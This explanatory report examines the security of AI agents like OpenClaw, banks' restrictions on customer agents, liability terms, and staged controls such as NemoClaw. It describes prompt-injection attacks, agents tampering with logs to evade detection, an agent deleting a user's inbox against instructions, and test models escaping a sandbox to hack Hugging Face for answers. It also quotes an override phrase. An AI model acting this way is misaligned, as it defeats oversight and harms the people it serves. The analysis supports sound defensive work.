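Testers have done something similar on QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that about 36% of 28 attempts to avoid detection worked. The methods included altering log files and hiding running processes.

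Records kept elsewhere may not help much if the agent uses an employee's account. The mail provider's log would show 300 messages downloaded with the employee's valid token, and the employee might well have downloaded them. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) warns that attackers who act through such legitimate channels can evade conventional intrusion detection.

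An employer can fix much of this without waiting for a better model. It can give the agent its own account, so that its actions can be told apart from the employee's, and send the logs to a separate system where the agent can add entries but not change them. Ge recommends that kind of log. The log would not prevent a leak, but the company could use it to find out what it had lost.

### The inbox that OpenClaw deleted

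An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it mass-deleted her email. Krebs on Security recounts that her screenshots showed her pleading with the agent by instant message and ordering it to stop.

In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) call this kind of failure "harmful misoperation" and expect it mainly when an instruction is vague, the agent cannot see the full state of the program it is using, or a task has many dependent steps. Yue's instruction was not vague. She had asked for exactly the safeguard a cautious employer would want, and she works on AI safety, so inexperience is a poor explanation.

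Her case is one anecdote about a personal project and doesn't show how often such failures happen. It does show a weakness in how she controlled the agent. Her order to stop, like her request for confirmation, was only a message to the model. A confirmation step in the program itself would have blocked each deletion until she approved it, whatever the model produced.

OpenClaw asks the user to approve some actions, but Li and colleagues list four vulnerabilities in its approval system. Some of them could let the program run a different command from the one the user saw and approved. They also cite a Microsoft assessment that most users choose "allow always", which approves every later action of the same type. An employee with 2,000 emails to sort has an obvious reason to choose that option, and the approval step then no longer protects the inbox.

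### What an update can fix

CVE-2026-25253 was a defect in one product, OpenClaw, whose panel accepted an address without checking it. The developers fixed it within days. On 17 February GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) described another case in which OpenClaw accepted a Gateway address without enough restrictions, this time from one of the agent's tools. By April public trackers had recorded more than 100 security advisories for OpenClaw, according to Li and colleagues, including nine new entries in four days in March. The total is high partly because many researchers were examining a program that had suddenly become famous.

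Exposed panels and malicious skills are also largely fixable. Developers can ship safer default settings, marketplaces can review skills before publishing them, and employers can block all outside skills. According to Li and colleagues, OpenClaw's developers later tightened the Gateway's authentication and introduced malware screening for skills, so the February counts describe an older, less secure version of the product.

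SecurityScorecard's researchers considered these ordinary problems the main ones, arguing in February that "the immediate risk is not autonomy, but access and exposed infrastructure". In their view, agents inherit old types of vulnerability and make the consequences worse. The evidence from that month mostly supports them. The malicious skills and open panels were numerous, and both relied on methods criminals already used against other software.

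But even a perfectly written OpenClaw with no skills and no exposed panel would still pass the supplier's email to a language model. Snyk's researchers noted that prompt injection has no equivalent in the older software marketplaces they compared with ClawHub. The agent could also still misjudge a task, as Yue's did. Shea-Blymyer said OpenClaw's developers can work hard on vulnerabilities but cannot easily remove the underlying problem, the agent's ability to act on its own, because that ability is what makes the agent attractive.

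Similar agents share OpenClaw's remaining problems. Li, Li and Li list 31 such projects and argue that the danger comes from a combination of properties they have in common. These agents read untrusted content, keep running without supervision, accept extensions and often have access to files and passwords. An employer can remove some of these properties and still use the agent. NanoClaw, one of the 31, runs in a sealed-off container, which limits the damage a misled agent can do but does not stop it from being misled.

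### How often attacks still succeed

If models stopped following injected instructions, the worked example above would be much less persuasive. Many attacks on such agents still worked in tests published in 2026, although the results do not include a success rate for attacks on the strongest models of late 2026.

The evaluation of QClaw included 205 attacks in 13 categories, and 113 (55%) succeeded. Attempts to obtain passwords and other credentials succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 27% for attempts to break in from outside. The overall result suggests that someone who can already give the agent instructions will often get what they want. It doesn't measure how often QClaw obeys a malicious email, because not all the attacks used injected text.

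InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, focused on instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Ge cites attack success rates of more than 60% against agents without special defences. Newer models may resist these attacks considerably better.

Ge also tested a defence in which a second model, acting as a judge, compares each action the agent proposes with the user's original task, then allows or blocks it. In the email example, sharing contracts with an outsider plainly doesn't match the user's request for a summary. Across a test set of 1,081 proposed actions, five judges blocked 93% to 98.5% of those that came from injected text or poisoned reference documents. Actions that came from malicious skills were harder to catch, and the more useful judges blocked 75% to 94% of them.

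These are good results, but an outsider can send as many emails as they like. If the judge misses 2% of malicious actions and each attempt is independent, an attacker whose emails always fool the agent would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one action past the judge in 50 tries. Ge's simulated attackers also knew nothing about the judge, and real ones might learn to evade it.

A stricter judge blocks more legitimate work. Among judges that run on a company's own computers, the one with the best balance stopped 98% of malicious actions but also 10% to 20% of harmless ones. Because attacks are rare, most blocked actions would be harmless. Ge calculates that if one action in 100 were malicious, only 23% of blocked actions would be attacks, even with the best result from a locally run judge. Employees who see that many false alarms may start approving everything, as many OpenClaw users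 already did.

The timing of the first bans fits a concern about agents better than one about CVE-2026-25253. Massive and Valere acted on 26 and 29 January, before depthfirst published its findings. The restrictions at Kakao, Naver and Karrot became public by 8 February, more than a week after the corrected version came out. A company might have had some reason to doubt that its staff would install it, since 78% of the panels with a visible title in SecurityScorecard's scan carried one of the program's older names. But an IT department worried only about this flaw could have required the new version. That update would not have stopped an agent from obeying the supplier's email.

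## Banks, shops and platforms that refuse their customers' agents

In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, announced that it was not letting customers use AI agents to access their accounts. Other large banks took similar positions within weeks. Unlike an employee with a work laptop, a bank's customer owns what the agent would handle, so a ban goes against the wishes of someone the bank serves.

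### What each bank restricted

On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The block covers moving money and paying bills (PYMNTS, 2026, *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*). Dimon called outside agents too risky for clients and the bank, which was building its own tools to deal with them. Meta had launched Muse, an AI personal assistant, in September, and other AI companies were adding tools for managing money.

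JPMorgan Chase's written rules are more permissive than Dimon was. Its *Terms of use* require an agent to identify itself, label its traffic and answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. The bank can still block any agent it likes, but these requirements would serve little purpose if it meant to refuse all agents permanently.

Citi does not let third-party agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital banking platforms, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. Customers can still give some outside providers read-only access. In November, Citi added a section on agents to its online user agreement (Citi, 2026). In it, Citi cautions customers against using agents and reserves the right to cut them off without notice, but most of the section is about who is responsible when something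 goes wrong.

Citi also defines an agent broadly enough to cover any technology that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for the customer. Read literally, this would include an ordinary web browser. JPMorgan's definition requires at least some autonomy.

Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorised. It wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account. On 27 October it asked customers not to share their bank passwords with AI assistants, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

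Morgan Stanley had blocked third-party agents from its platforms by late October, according to an unnamed source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Charles Schwab, a large brokerage, was blocking agents it had not authorised. Its chief executive, Richard Wurster, said Schwab wanted "control over authentication and the experience".

Some of the November announcements warned customers about liability rather than banning agents. PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens emailed its customers the same week. According to 송, both banks refuse responsibility for what a customer's agent does. Wells Fargo reserves the right to block "certain third-party AI tools" under terms that took effect on 24 November, which it summarizes in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). If the bank doesn't block an agent, it may treat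 the agent's requests as the customer's own.

| Institution | Blocks outside agents? | Makes the customer answer for the agent? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Yes, from logging in or acting | Yes, including for misunderstood instructions | Chief executive's statement; terms of use |
| Citi | Yes, but some read-only access continues | Yes, even if the agent leaks the password | Bank's statement; user agreement |
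| Bank of America | Limits access to consumer deposits | Still working out liability in October | Interview with CNBC |
| Morgan Stanley | Yes | Not known | One unnamed source |
| Charles Schwab | Yes, unless authorised | Not known | Chief executive's statement |
| PNC | Not known | Yes | Press reports |
| Citizens | Not known | Yes | Press reports of an email to customers |
| Wells Fargo | Reserves the right to | May treat the agent's requests as the customer's | Bank's summary of its terms |

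Banks outside the United States also restricted customers' agents. Royal Bank of Canada and Bank of Montreal did so in the same two months. In Britain, the Telegraph reported precautionary bans at HSBC, Barclays, Lloyds, NatWest and Nationwide.

### Reading and acting

Citi's policy separates reading an account from acting on it. An agent that only reads could warn a customer that their balance will not cover the rent, but it could not move money from savings to prevent the missed payment.

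A customer who gives a service their password cannot limit that service to reading the account, because whoever holds the password can normally do whatever the customer can do online. To allow reading alone, a bank has to offer another form of access. It can let the customer log in on the bank's own site and approve a particular service, which then receives a token limited to balances and past transactions. Someone who steals that token can learn a lot about the customer but cannot use it to send a payment.

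Budgeting apps went through a similar change. The companies that collected data for them used to ask customers for their passwords and log in as them, a practice called screen scraping. In 2018, JPMorgan signed one of the first data-sharing agreements with Plaid, the largest of these companies, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*.

Read-only access still has risks, because bank statements can reveal a person's employer, doctor and political donations. A Citi customer who gives an agent access authorises the bank to disclose sensitive personal information to it, and Citi's privacy notice does not cover what the agent's operator does with that information. An agent that reads statements and also opens strangers' emails could leak those details without moving any money. The banks nevertheless bar agents only from making transactions,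 probably because payments can be hard to reverse and lead to disputes over who should cover the loss.

### Following one payment

Suppose a customer gives an agent their Citi password and asks it to pay a $120 electricity bill. The customer has authorised the agent but has not told Citi. Citi first sees a login with the correct user ID and password.

Citi's customers promise not to give their login details to "any other person". Whether a program counts as a person is debatable, but this matters less because Citi's agreement treats any access with valid credentials as authorised, whoever uses them. If Citi sends a code to the customer's phone as an extra check, the customer can pass that to the agent too. If Citi instead recognises the agent and blocks it, the bill it was meant to pay goes unpaid and the customer may owe a late fee.

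If the agent logs in and pays the right company $120, nobody has a reason to ask who authorised the payment. People dispute this when something goes wrong, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of error.

**The agent makes a mistake.** It misreads the decimal point and pays $1,200. The customer authorised a payment, but not for that amount. Citi holds the customer responsible if an agent misinterprets instructions or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The bank also accepts no duty to investigate whether a payment conflicts with the customer's prompt, which it would struggle to do anyway because the prompt went to the agent.

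US law seems to support Citi here. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits how much a consumer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. But under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, a customer who gives someone access is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority. This applies until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The interpretation uses a family member and a co-worker as examples and, as 송 points out, does not mention AI agents.

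The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an agent doesn't count as one. A bank could argue that the customer gave access to the company operating the agent. With a program like OpenClaw, which runs on the customer's laptop, there may be no such company, and the bank might argue that the customer made the transfer with a faulty tool. The customer would probably bear the loss under either argument, unless the electricity company returned the extra money.

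**A stranger misleads the agent.** The bill arrives by email with a hidden instruction to send $1,200 to another account, and the agent sends the money. The customer did not want the payment and got nothing from it, but the agent made it with a password the customer had willingly given it.

The bank could again argue that a delegate had exceeded its authority, and the customer could point out that a criminal caused the transfer. The Bureau has said that a transfer is unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing their login details and then uses them, but here the fraudster only deceived the agent and never had the login details. Neither comparison fits well, and a court could reasonably rule for either side.

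Suppose hackers break into the company that runs a customer's agent, steal the customer's bank password and take $5,000. Citi would treat this withdrawal as authorised too, because its agreement covers anything done with credentials that the customer gave to an agent and that somebody then "shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed". This sentence of the agreement lacks the exception for applicable law that Citi included for the agent's own errors.

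Citi's position looks weakest here. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual authority to do so and the consumer received no benefit from it. The hackers fit that description, and the customer never gave them the password. A customer who reported the theft within two business days of learning about it would lose at most $50 if the transfer counted as unauthorised, but the whole $5,000 under Citi's wording.

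The underlying statute, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, prohibits agreements in which consumers waive the rights it gives them. A bank also cannot increase a customer's liability because the customer was careless, even if, according to the official interpretation, they wrote their PIN on their bank card. Giving a password to an agent may be unwise, but it is hard to see why a customer who does so should have less protection than one who wrote their PIN on their card.

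No court or regulator appears to have tested the new terms, according to reporting that 송 cites. A Citi spokesperson said the bank had changed the agreement to make clear that customers are responsible for activity through agents they give access to. The leak clause could discourage customers from making a claim even if it would fail in court. Business customers have less protection because Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. Citi's agreement also applies to some small businesses, which accept responsibility for unauthorised access by third parties using their credentials.

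Each of these disputes would require evidence. In a lawsuit over a consumer account, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised, and a record of a login with the right password would not settle this. Fortune (2026) describes better evidence for a purchase as a chain connecting the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the records of the retailer and the payment service. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but would not expressly require the whole chain.

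Robinhood, an American brokerage, allows agents but limits the possible loss. It keeps the agent's money in a separate account, lets the customer set firm spending limits and provides a one-tap shutoff. A customer with $500 in that account can work out the worst case before starting. Customers still accept "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to the blog XOOMAR, which cites American Banker.

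### Idle savings

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. They pay very little interest on many everyday accounts and lend the money at higher rates. Customers could often earn more elsewhere, but comparing rates and opening accounts are tedious, so many leave their money where it is. An agent could do this work every week.

Albu reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, estimates that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average American checking account pays 0.1%. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10.

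JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes the banks would pay 3% on every dollar. Many customers would ignore agents or keep some cash available for bills, and some of the money belongs to businesses that need it for daily operations. Even a tenth of the figure would be almost $5 billion a year.

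The Telegraph cites estimates by the consulting firm McKinsey that agents could move up to £700 billion in Britain and cost banks there a fifth or more of their profit from deposits. The £700 billion figure is a maximum that assumes favourable conditions.

According to Albu, American lenders told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products. They can present this as a public concern because banks fund loans with cheap deposits, and a sudden outflow could weaken them. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. But the outflow would also leave many savers better off, and a bank that prevents it protects its own profit.

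The banks' restrictions do not show which motive mattered more. JPMorgan's block includes paying bills, which has little to do with customers chasing higher interest, so the fear of losing deposits cannot explain the whole restriction. An agent with read-only access can also find a better savings account and tell the customer how to switch. But customers who have to make the transfer themselves may never do it, and the banks have long profited from that inaction.

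Bank of America's preference for human approval serves both purposes. It would stop an agent from emptying an account because of a malicious email, but also slow the weekly search for better rates. Citi's new terms exempt its own agents. This makes sense for security, since the bank can inspect and limit its own software, but it also gives Citi's agents an advantage over Meta's.

The conditions the banks gave for lifting the restrictions may eventually provide a better test of their motives. JPMorgan said it was waiting for its own protective tools, and Bank of America for rules on liability. If both arrive and the banks still refuse agents that move savings to a competitor, security will be a much less convincing explanation for the restrictions.

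### Evidence of harm to customers

On 22 October the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that some agents had entered bank accounts and tried to take actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions. The report supports the banks' case, because Dimon had warned nine days earlier about agents exceeding their instructions. The evidence is thin, though. A bank can see from its records what an agent tried to do but usually not what the customer asked for, so a transfer that looks strange to the bank may be one the customer requested.

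Press coverage also blurred the difference between agents that break a bank's rules and agents that malfunction. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes agents that accessed accounts or attempted transactions "in breach of policy". If a bank bans agents, even an agent that does exactly what its user wants breaches the bank's policy. Such cases show that customers are using agents where the bank does not want them, but do not show whether the agents work properly.

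The source quoted by Dunya News said Morgan Stanley had seen no unauthorised or rogue agents. Wurster receives a daily count of the agents that Schwab blocks and said "it's not many", because he thought people were not using agents that way in their financial lives. These statements deserve some weight because reporting a serious problem would have made the firms' blocks easier to defend. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, so it might miss one that imitates a person's mouse movements.

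None of these reports identifies a customer who lost money. This fits a banking source's statement in Dunya News that banks typically flag and block transactions by agents using a customer's password. It also means that the bans on both sides of the Atlantic were largely precautionary, though usually only the British ones are described that way. Acting early is reasonable for a bank, since a flaw in a popular agent could affect thousands of accounts on the same day. The security concern rests mainly on tests of other agents, such as the attacks on QClaw, and on incidents such as the deletion of Summer Yue's email.

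### Amazon and Perplexity

In a similar dispute, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the AI browser Comet, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser and continuing after Amazon told it to stop. The lawsuit relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation.

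The main question in the case is whether Comet may enter Amazon customers' accounts when the customers have agreed but Amazon has refused. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco found that Amazon was likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, that barred Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order later that month. Neither ruling finally decided whether Perplexity had broken the law.

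Amazon's argument draws on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that accessed Facebook accounts with the users' permission. The court held that this permission was no longer enough once Facebook had sent Power a letter telling it to stop. The judges gave the example of someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun; the bank can turn that person away even though the friend agreed to the visit.

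The decision against Power depended on Facebook's clear refusal, and did not require Power to be dangerous, so the same reasoning might cover Comet even if Perplexity objects that it is harmless. If the courts apply that reasoning to agents, a bank could send a letter to an agent's maker and then sue the maker if the agent kept logging in. The new account terms don't give the bank such a claim because they bind only the customer.

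Amazon, like the banks, has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells advertising in its search results, and a shopping agent can skip the advertisements. Perplexity accused Amazon of putting this income ahead of its customers' interests. Amazon also offers its own AI shopping tools, including one that buys from other companies' websites for customers. Amazon, the largest American online shop, has also blocked Meta's Muse, which the largest American bank has refused too.

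### Google and OpenClaw

In February 2026 Google suspended some OpenClaw users from Antigravity, its coding tool. They had used their Antigravity logins to run OpenClaw on Gemini, Google's language model. Their subscriptions covered Google's own tool at a fixed monthly price that did not account for an agent running around the clock. Varun Mohan, who worked on Antigravity at Google, wrote on X that the extra traffic had badly degraded the service for other customers.

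This was an access ban in that Google shut out customers for connecting their own agent, but the dispute was mostly about price and capacity. The agents were not moving anyone's money or opening private accounts, and Google was selling the same models to developers who paid by usage. Counting it alongside JPMorgan's block as evidence that companies fear autonomous software would be a misreading.

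### Delegating to an agent

Perplexity responded to Amazon's lawsuit by arguing that software acting for a user should have the same permissions as the user. In its view, the software does not have to identify itself, because it only does what the user could do by hand.

People often delegate shopping to a friend or bill payments to an accountant, and shops do not normally ask whether a customer is buying for someone else. If companies could refuse every outside agent, customers might be left with the companies' own agents, and a bank has little reason to offer an agent that recommends a competitor's savings account.

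Banks accept delegation too, but on terms that an agent with a borrowed password does not meet. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets customers appoint other people to use their accounts. Each delegate gets a separate username and password. Some can only view the account, while others can make specified transactions, and the customer can withdraw the permission. The bank therefore knows who is acting and can stop the delegate without locking out the customer.

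Wells Fargo's May agreement already made customers responsible for their human delegates' transactions, including those they "did not want or intend". The November terms, which 송 cites for this rule, extended it to AI agents. The bank would be more consistent if it also gave AI agents the separate login and limits that human delegates get.

An agent's failure can affect many more people than a human helper's, which weakens the agent makers' comparison between the two. An accountant's mistake usually affects a few clients, and other accountants will probably not make the same one at the same time. Millions of people may use the same agent, so one malicious instruction that works on it could work on many of their accounts. Banks therefore have a reason to check an agent more carefully than they would check a person helping a customer.

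The bank can make that check only if it can recognise the agent, so JPMorgan requires agents to identify themselves. But an agent that does so at JPMorgan or Amazon is easy to block, while one that passes for a person may get through. As long as these companies turn away nearly every outside agent, makers have an incentive to disguise theirs.

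## What companies allow in place of a full ban

Several employers that restricted OpenClaw in early 2026 soon began testing it. Employers control every part of an agent on their own equipment, including its accounts, files and instructions. A bank has the same control over an agent it runs itself, but it can only guess what a customer told an agent to do.

Companies usually move from a ban to regular use in about four steps. For example, a company that wants an agent to handle supplier invoices could start by running it on a spare computer with made-up invoices, then let it read the real ones and point out errors. Later, the agent might prepare payments for a clerk to release. Finally, it might pay known suppliers by itself, up to $500 per invoice and $5,000 a day.

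| Step | What the agent can reach | Who approves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on an isolated machine | Test files and test accounts | Whoever authorises the trial | The machine turns out to be connected to something important; the test misses problems that real data would cause |
| Read-only access | Chosen mailboxes, folders or records | The owner of the data, once | The agent leaks what it reads or gives bad advice |
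| Action with human approval | The same data, plus changes it proposes | An employee, for each action | The employee approves a harmful action by mistake or out of habit |
| Action within fixed limits | Listed systems, up to a set amount | A manager, who sets the limits in advance | The agent does harm that the limits allow, perhaps many times |

Companies can skip steps or go back to an earlier one.

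### Trials on a spare machine

After banning OpenClaw in January, Valere let a research team test it on an old computer and gave a team 60 days to find safeguards. Dubrink, a compliance-software company in Prague, bought a separate machine for OpenClaw. WIRED reported on both trials in February.

A trial on a spare machine costs little, and the company loses nothing important if the agent wipes the disk. Testers can watch which files the agent opens, what it installs and where it connects, but they learn less about how it would treat a mailbox containing ten years of client correspondence. The machine also has to be properly separate, because an old laptop still signed in to an employee's work account gives the agent much of the access the ban was supposed to prevent.

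Valere's 60 days would have run out by about mid-April. Neither company appears to have published its conclusions. It is hard to infer much from that, since a company might publish nothing whether it had approved OpenClaw or lost interest.

Massive, an internet proxy company, kept OpenClaw off its own systems but built a product, ClawPod, for other people's OpenClaw agents. Massive explains on the product's website that many sites block an agent after repeated requests from one internet address. ClawPod gives the agent a real browser and sends its requests through home internet connections in more than 195 countries, so that sites see "normal traffic, not a bot". In May 2026, ClawPod was still available on skills.sh, a directory of add-ons for agents. The instructions there tell an agent to suggest ClawPod if a site blocks its other tools.

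Massive's experiment therefore led to a new line of business, but there is no sign that it led to permission for the company's own staff. ClawPod also helps agents pass for ordinary visitors, as Amazon accuses Perplexity's browser of doing. Massive says it blocks more than 5 million domains, suspends accounts that show signs of abuse, and distinguishes between public pages and pages behind a login. If it enforces these limits, ClawPod is of little use for getting into bank accounts, but it still makes it harder for websites to refuse agents.

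### Reading and asking first

An agent with read-only access can still leak data. Opening a web page counts as reading, but the address the agent requests can contain a customer's name or a password, which the site's operator then receives. To prevent this, a company has to restrict which sites the agent can open as well as what it can change.

People may also act on what an agent writes. In March 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its in-house agents had posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*. Another employee followed the advice and accidentally gave colleagues access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had looked at the data. An agent that can only read and advise could cause the same kind of incident, because this one only posted text and a person with more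 access exposed the data.

Requiring a person to approve each action an agent takes is time-consuming. At 30 seconds each, checking 500 actions a day would take an employee more than four hours. IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026) calls full manual review impractical and recommends that people design and enforce limits instead of approving individual outputs. Deloitte, the consulting firm, warns banks that requiring a person at every step might cancel out the efficiency gains.

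Both firms sell services to companies that adopt AI, so they have some interest in fewer interruptions. But they are probably right about routine actions, especially since many OpenClaw users already choose "allow always" to avoid the prompts. Approval is more practical for a few serious actions, such as the payments, deletions and external messages on IMDA's list. If only 20 of the 500 actions are payments, checking them takes ten minutes, and the employee is more likely to read each one.

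### Banks' limits on their own agents

The major US banks already use agents in payments, wealth management and other parts of their business. By November 2026, several large and mid-sized banks were tightening the limits on these agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They were reacting to an incident at OpenAI that summer.

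OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals and given them almost no access to the outside world, but they found a way onto the internet. They also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. One of the models was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

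Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed with the many headlines that called the agent "rogue". He said that "it was asked to do something, and it did it", and that its solution was to cheat (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). That should not reassure a bank much, because its agent might also reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. But OpenAI had asked its models to hack and had removed safeguards that would normally discourage it, whereas an agent that processes loan applications has no instructions to hack. The incident is strong evidence that a capable model can get out of a restricted environment, but much weaker evidence that a bank's agent would try.

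The banks' new limits include a cap on how long an agent can keep working. Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an unexpected action can create weaknesses that are hard to spot at the time, and that the problems can compound if the agent continues. Stopping the agent regularly gives staff a chance to check for such problems, but it does little to prevent damage that takes only seconds. At Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, an agent with wrongly configured permissions deleted and recreated a live system, causing a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report cited by Axios. Narrower permissions would have helped more in that case than a time limit.

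The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026) reports that banks are also limiting how much work an agent can do, which reduces both the cost and the possible damage. In the invoice example, the daily limit caps what a criminal who fools the agent can steal at $5,000 a day. If somebody checks the payments only once a month, the loss could still reach $100,000 over 20 working days, so the limit isn't worth much without frequent checks.

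The banks are moving passwords and activity records out of their agents' reach, so that an agent cannot find an employee's password and use it to get around the restrictions on its own account. They are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials anyway.

Another measure is to separate agents from critical systems, and test environments from daily operations. OpenAI had isolated its test too, but left one connection open so the models could install software, and they got out through an unknown flaw in that connection. A bank's agent needs connections to be useful, so the bank has to monitor any it leaves open.

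The banks are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created, which might keep running after the agent stopped. However, staff may not use a switch in time. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

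That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, but it shows why a shutdown plan should specify what evidence is enough to stop an agent. Stopping an agent that detects fraud can also be costly, so banks are testing backup processes for fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews. Employees who know that the work will continue can justify stopping an agent on weaker evidence.

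All of this comes from unnamed sources, and only one source described some of the measures. Reuters names no bank and gives no figure for how long an agent may run. Some of the controls existed before the incident, and no bank had suffered a similar incident, according to The News International. The report is good evidence that banks are worried and making changes, but it doesn't show how strict the limits are.

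Companies can also tighten limits on agents they have already allowed. One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. Even a bank that has tested an agent thoroughly may want to restrict it again because, as the risk specialist Naresh Raheja told Reuters, agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal.

### NemoClaw

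Some companies would rather install a safer version of OpenClaw than design these limits themselves. The chipmaker Nvidia released one, NemoClaw, as a free early preview on 16 March 2026. Anthropic and Perplexity promoted competing agents the same month. Gael Breton, co-founder of the marketing-education company Authority Hacker, wrote that Anthropic's agent could do 90% of what OpenClaw does "in a 90% more secure way", but nobody seems to have measured either figure.

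NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, where the agent can write only to its own folder and a few temporary locations. A second program, OpenShell, controls the sandbox's connections. If the agent tries to reach a site that is not on the allowed list, OpenShell blocks the request and asks the operator to approve or deny it. OpenShell also keeps the key for the language model outside the sandbox. For most large model providers, the agent has only a placeholder, which OpenShell replaces with the real key as the request leaves. A hijacked agent therefore cannot copy the real key, which makes this a practical way to do what the banks want.

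How much protection NemoClaw gives a company depends on the setting the company chooses. Nvidia's *Network Policies* describes four. "Restricted" limits the agent to a short basic list of destinations. "Balanced", the default, adds sites for downloading software and searching the web, but no messaging. "Open" adds services such as Slack, Outlook and WhatsApp. "Personal" lets the agent contact almost any web server without asking, and Nvidia warns that the agent could then send out files or any credentials visible in the sandbox. An employer that approves NemoClaw without specifying a setting could be approving any of these.

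An agent limited to a short list of destinations can still leak data. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* calls each permitted destination "a potential data exfiltration path". An agent that answers email needs a connection to the mail service, so the supplier's hidden request could still get it to forward contracts attached to old messages. NemoClaw would protect only the other files on the laptop.

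NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* acknowledges that NemoClaw adds no protection of its own against prompt injection. It relies on OpenClaw, which scans for suspicious phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" and puts markers around text from outside. The scan would miss a polite request to send some contracts, and the markers help only if the model acts on them.

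The approval prompts also give the operator less control than they seem to. Once the operator approves a destination, the agent can use it repeatedly. Nvidia's documentation is inconsistent about how long approval lasts. According to one page, it applies "for the session", but according to another, it survives restarts and ends only when the operator destroys and recreates the sandbox. The longer period is the safer assumption. Adversa AI's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Agent Security Risks*, a rating by a security vendor, points out that the agent can run commands inside the sandbox without any approval. It also reports that people have demonstrated several ways to get data out through connections that NemoClaw allows by default, though it credits the sandbox with limiting the damage.

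In spring 2026, NVIDIA labelled NemoClaw "not production-ready" and supplied it without a warranty (NVIDIA, 2026). In a more recent press release, NVIDIA promises "greater control and stronger governance" of agents, but the technical documentation is a better guide to what a buyer would get. NemoClaw isolates an agent well and controls its outbound connections. A company that connects it to real mailboxes still needs to limit the agent to read-only access or require human approval, because the sandbox cannot distinguish a legitimate email from one containing a stolen contract.

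### Conditions that recur

Several conditions appear in the banks' limits, NemoClaw, and the advice from Microsoft and Singapore's IMDA. They also overlap with OWASP's guidance on agents, as summarised by the security company Penligent. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers. The last column gives a way an auditor could test each condition.

| Condition | Who uses or recommends it | Possible test |
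|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own login | US banks, Microsoft | Check whether the logs distinguish the agent from employees |
| The agent gets only the access it needs | US banks, NemoClaw, OWASP | Compare its permissions with its task |
| The agent stays away from critical systems | US banks, IMDA, Microsoft | Try to reach those systems from the agent's machine |
| Passwords and keys stay out of reach | US banks, NemoClaw | Search the agent's environment for working credentials |
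| A person approves serious actions | IMDA, OWASP | Try to make a payment without approval |
| Staff monitor the agent | US banks, OWASP | Stage a suspicious action and see who notices |

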